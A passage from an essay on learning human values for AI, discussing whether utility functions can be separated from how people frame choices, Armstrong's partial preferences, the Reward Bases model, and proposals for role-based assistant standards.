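To extract a utility function from the planner, we would have to separate its goals from its picture of the world. According to a philosophical argument from 2024, we cannot do this completely for human beings. Nobody can plan with a full description of the world, so people divide it into a manageable number of situations and options. On this argument, these divisions partly make up what people value.

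One of its examples is Masha, who grew up in a religious Jewish household and is now an atheist. She no longer believes she should keep meat and dairy separate, but when she plans lunch she still asks herself which of the two to have. If she instead asked whether to have something spicy, she might choose a different meal. Her old values still affect what she does, although they are no longer among her explicit goals.

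A defender of the simpler view could say that such divisions only reflect goals. This would be true of a robot we designed for a hedge maze. We would first decide what to reward, then work out which division of the maze would help the robot earn the most reward for the least computation. A robot that had to find the exit would need only a floor plan, while one that trimmed the hedges would need to know their height.

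We can't do this for people, because how they divide experience into events also depends on other things, including language. In one study, participants watched videos and pressed a key whenever they thought a new event had begun. French speakers were more likely than German speakers to mark a new event when something changed direction, which matches a difference in how the two languages use verbs of motion. Memories of past events also keep their divisions, and revising them all whenever a person's goals changed would take a lot of effort.

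On this argument, Masha is ambivalent, and she could resolve her ambivalence by changing either her explicit goals or the questions she asks. This is the hardest step to accept, because Masha might say that her question about meat and dairy is just a leftover, as Ruth would say of her turn towards home. The argument also reports finding no experiments on whether people's past values survive in this way.

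But even if the divisions are not themselves values, they create a problem for the hidden utility hypothesis. In another example, Hamza cares about birds and compares windows by whether they are single- or double-glazed. He knows that a visible coating protects birds better, but doesn't think to consider coatings when choosing. Someone who extracted Hamza's utilities and applied them to the options he considered would still buy the wrong window. Similarly, if the man at machine A asks himself only whether to have chocolate or nothing, he may plan carefully and still choose chocolate because he never considered water.

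### Doing without one discovered reward

In *Fake Utility Functions*, Yudkowsky argues that expecting to compress human morality into a simple utility function is like expecting to compress a large computer file into 10 bits. This doesn't rule out a complicated utility function, and Armstrong proposes to construct one from what he calls partial preferences. A person has a partial preference when she imagines two situations that differ in a few respects and judges one to be better. Armstrong would put these judgements on a common scale, weight them, and resolve conflicts between them, taking into account what the person thinks about her own preferences.

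Suppose the man judges water better than chocolate by 3 when he is full, and chocolate better than water by 6 when he is hungry. He also thinks he should eat less sugar, which counts for 4 in favour of water at any time. If we simply add these up, water is better by 7 when he is full and chocolate is better by 2 when he is hungry. A helper would bring him water after his box of chocolates, on either floor. His habit of pressing A would make no difference, because it doesn't involve comparing imagined situations.

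If we doubled the weight of his judgement about sugar, water would be better by 2 even when he was hungry. We can't determine the right weight from his behaviour or his brain, so choosing one is a normative assumption. Armstrong's approach makes such assumptions explicit, but people who disagree about them will construct different utility functions for the same man.

Another option is to keep several rewards separate. *Reward Bases*, a 2024 paper, presents a model in which the brain learns a separate value for each type of reward and weights them by the body's current needs:

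value of an action = sum of (current weight of each type of reward × stored value of that type)

Suppose machine A has a stored value of 10 for sugar, machine B has a stored value of 4 for water, and sugar and water each start with a weight of 1. Eating the chocolates reduces sugar's weight to 0.1, so A's value immediately falls to 1 while B's stays at 4. A standard model-free learner would have to press A several times to discover the change. The paper uses this reweighting to explain why dopamine activity changed without relearning in rats that worked for food or sucrose after eating their fill of one of them.

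A helper who kept separate records this way would bring the man water now and chocolate when he was hungry again. But the model predicts that the man would switch to B himself, so it can't explain his habit downstairs. The model also works best for bodily needs. Hunger and thirst can set the weights of sugar and water, but we can't use a bodily state to weigh Ruth's pleasure in pastries against her resolution to stop buying them.

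Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue that an AI system should not aim to satisfy preferences. They say preferences fail to capture much of what people mean by their values, and that some values may not be comparable on a single scale. They propose that an AI system should follow standards suited to its role, such as that of an assistant, and that the people it affects should negotiate these standards.

An assistant of this kind would not need to calculate what chocolate is worth to the man. If he asked for chocolate, it might mention that he had just eaten a whole box, then bring him the chocolate if he still wanted it. If he reached for machine A without asking for anything, it might remind him that B has water, or leave him alone. It would not give him a drug to make him easier to please, even if doing so would maximise some utility function consistent with his behaviour. The people who negotiated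 its standards would still have to decide when a reminder is helpful and when it is intrusive, and that would depend on which of his choices they considered mistakes.
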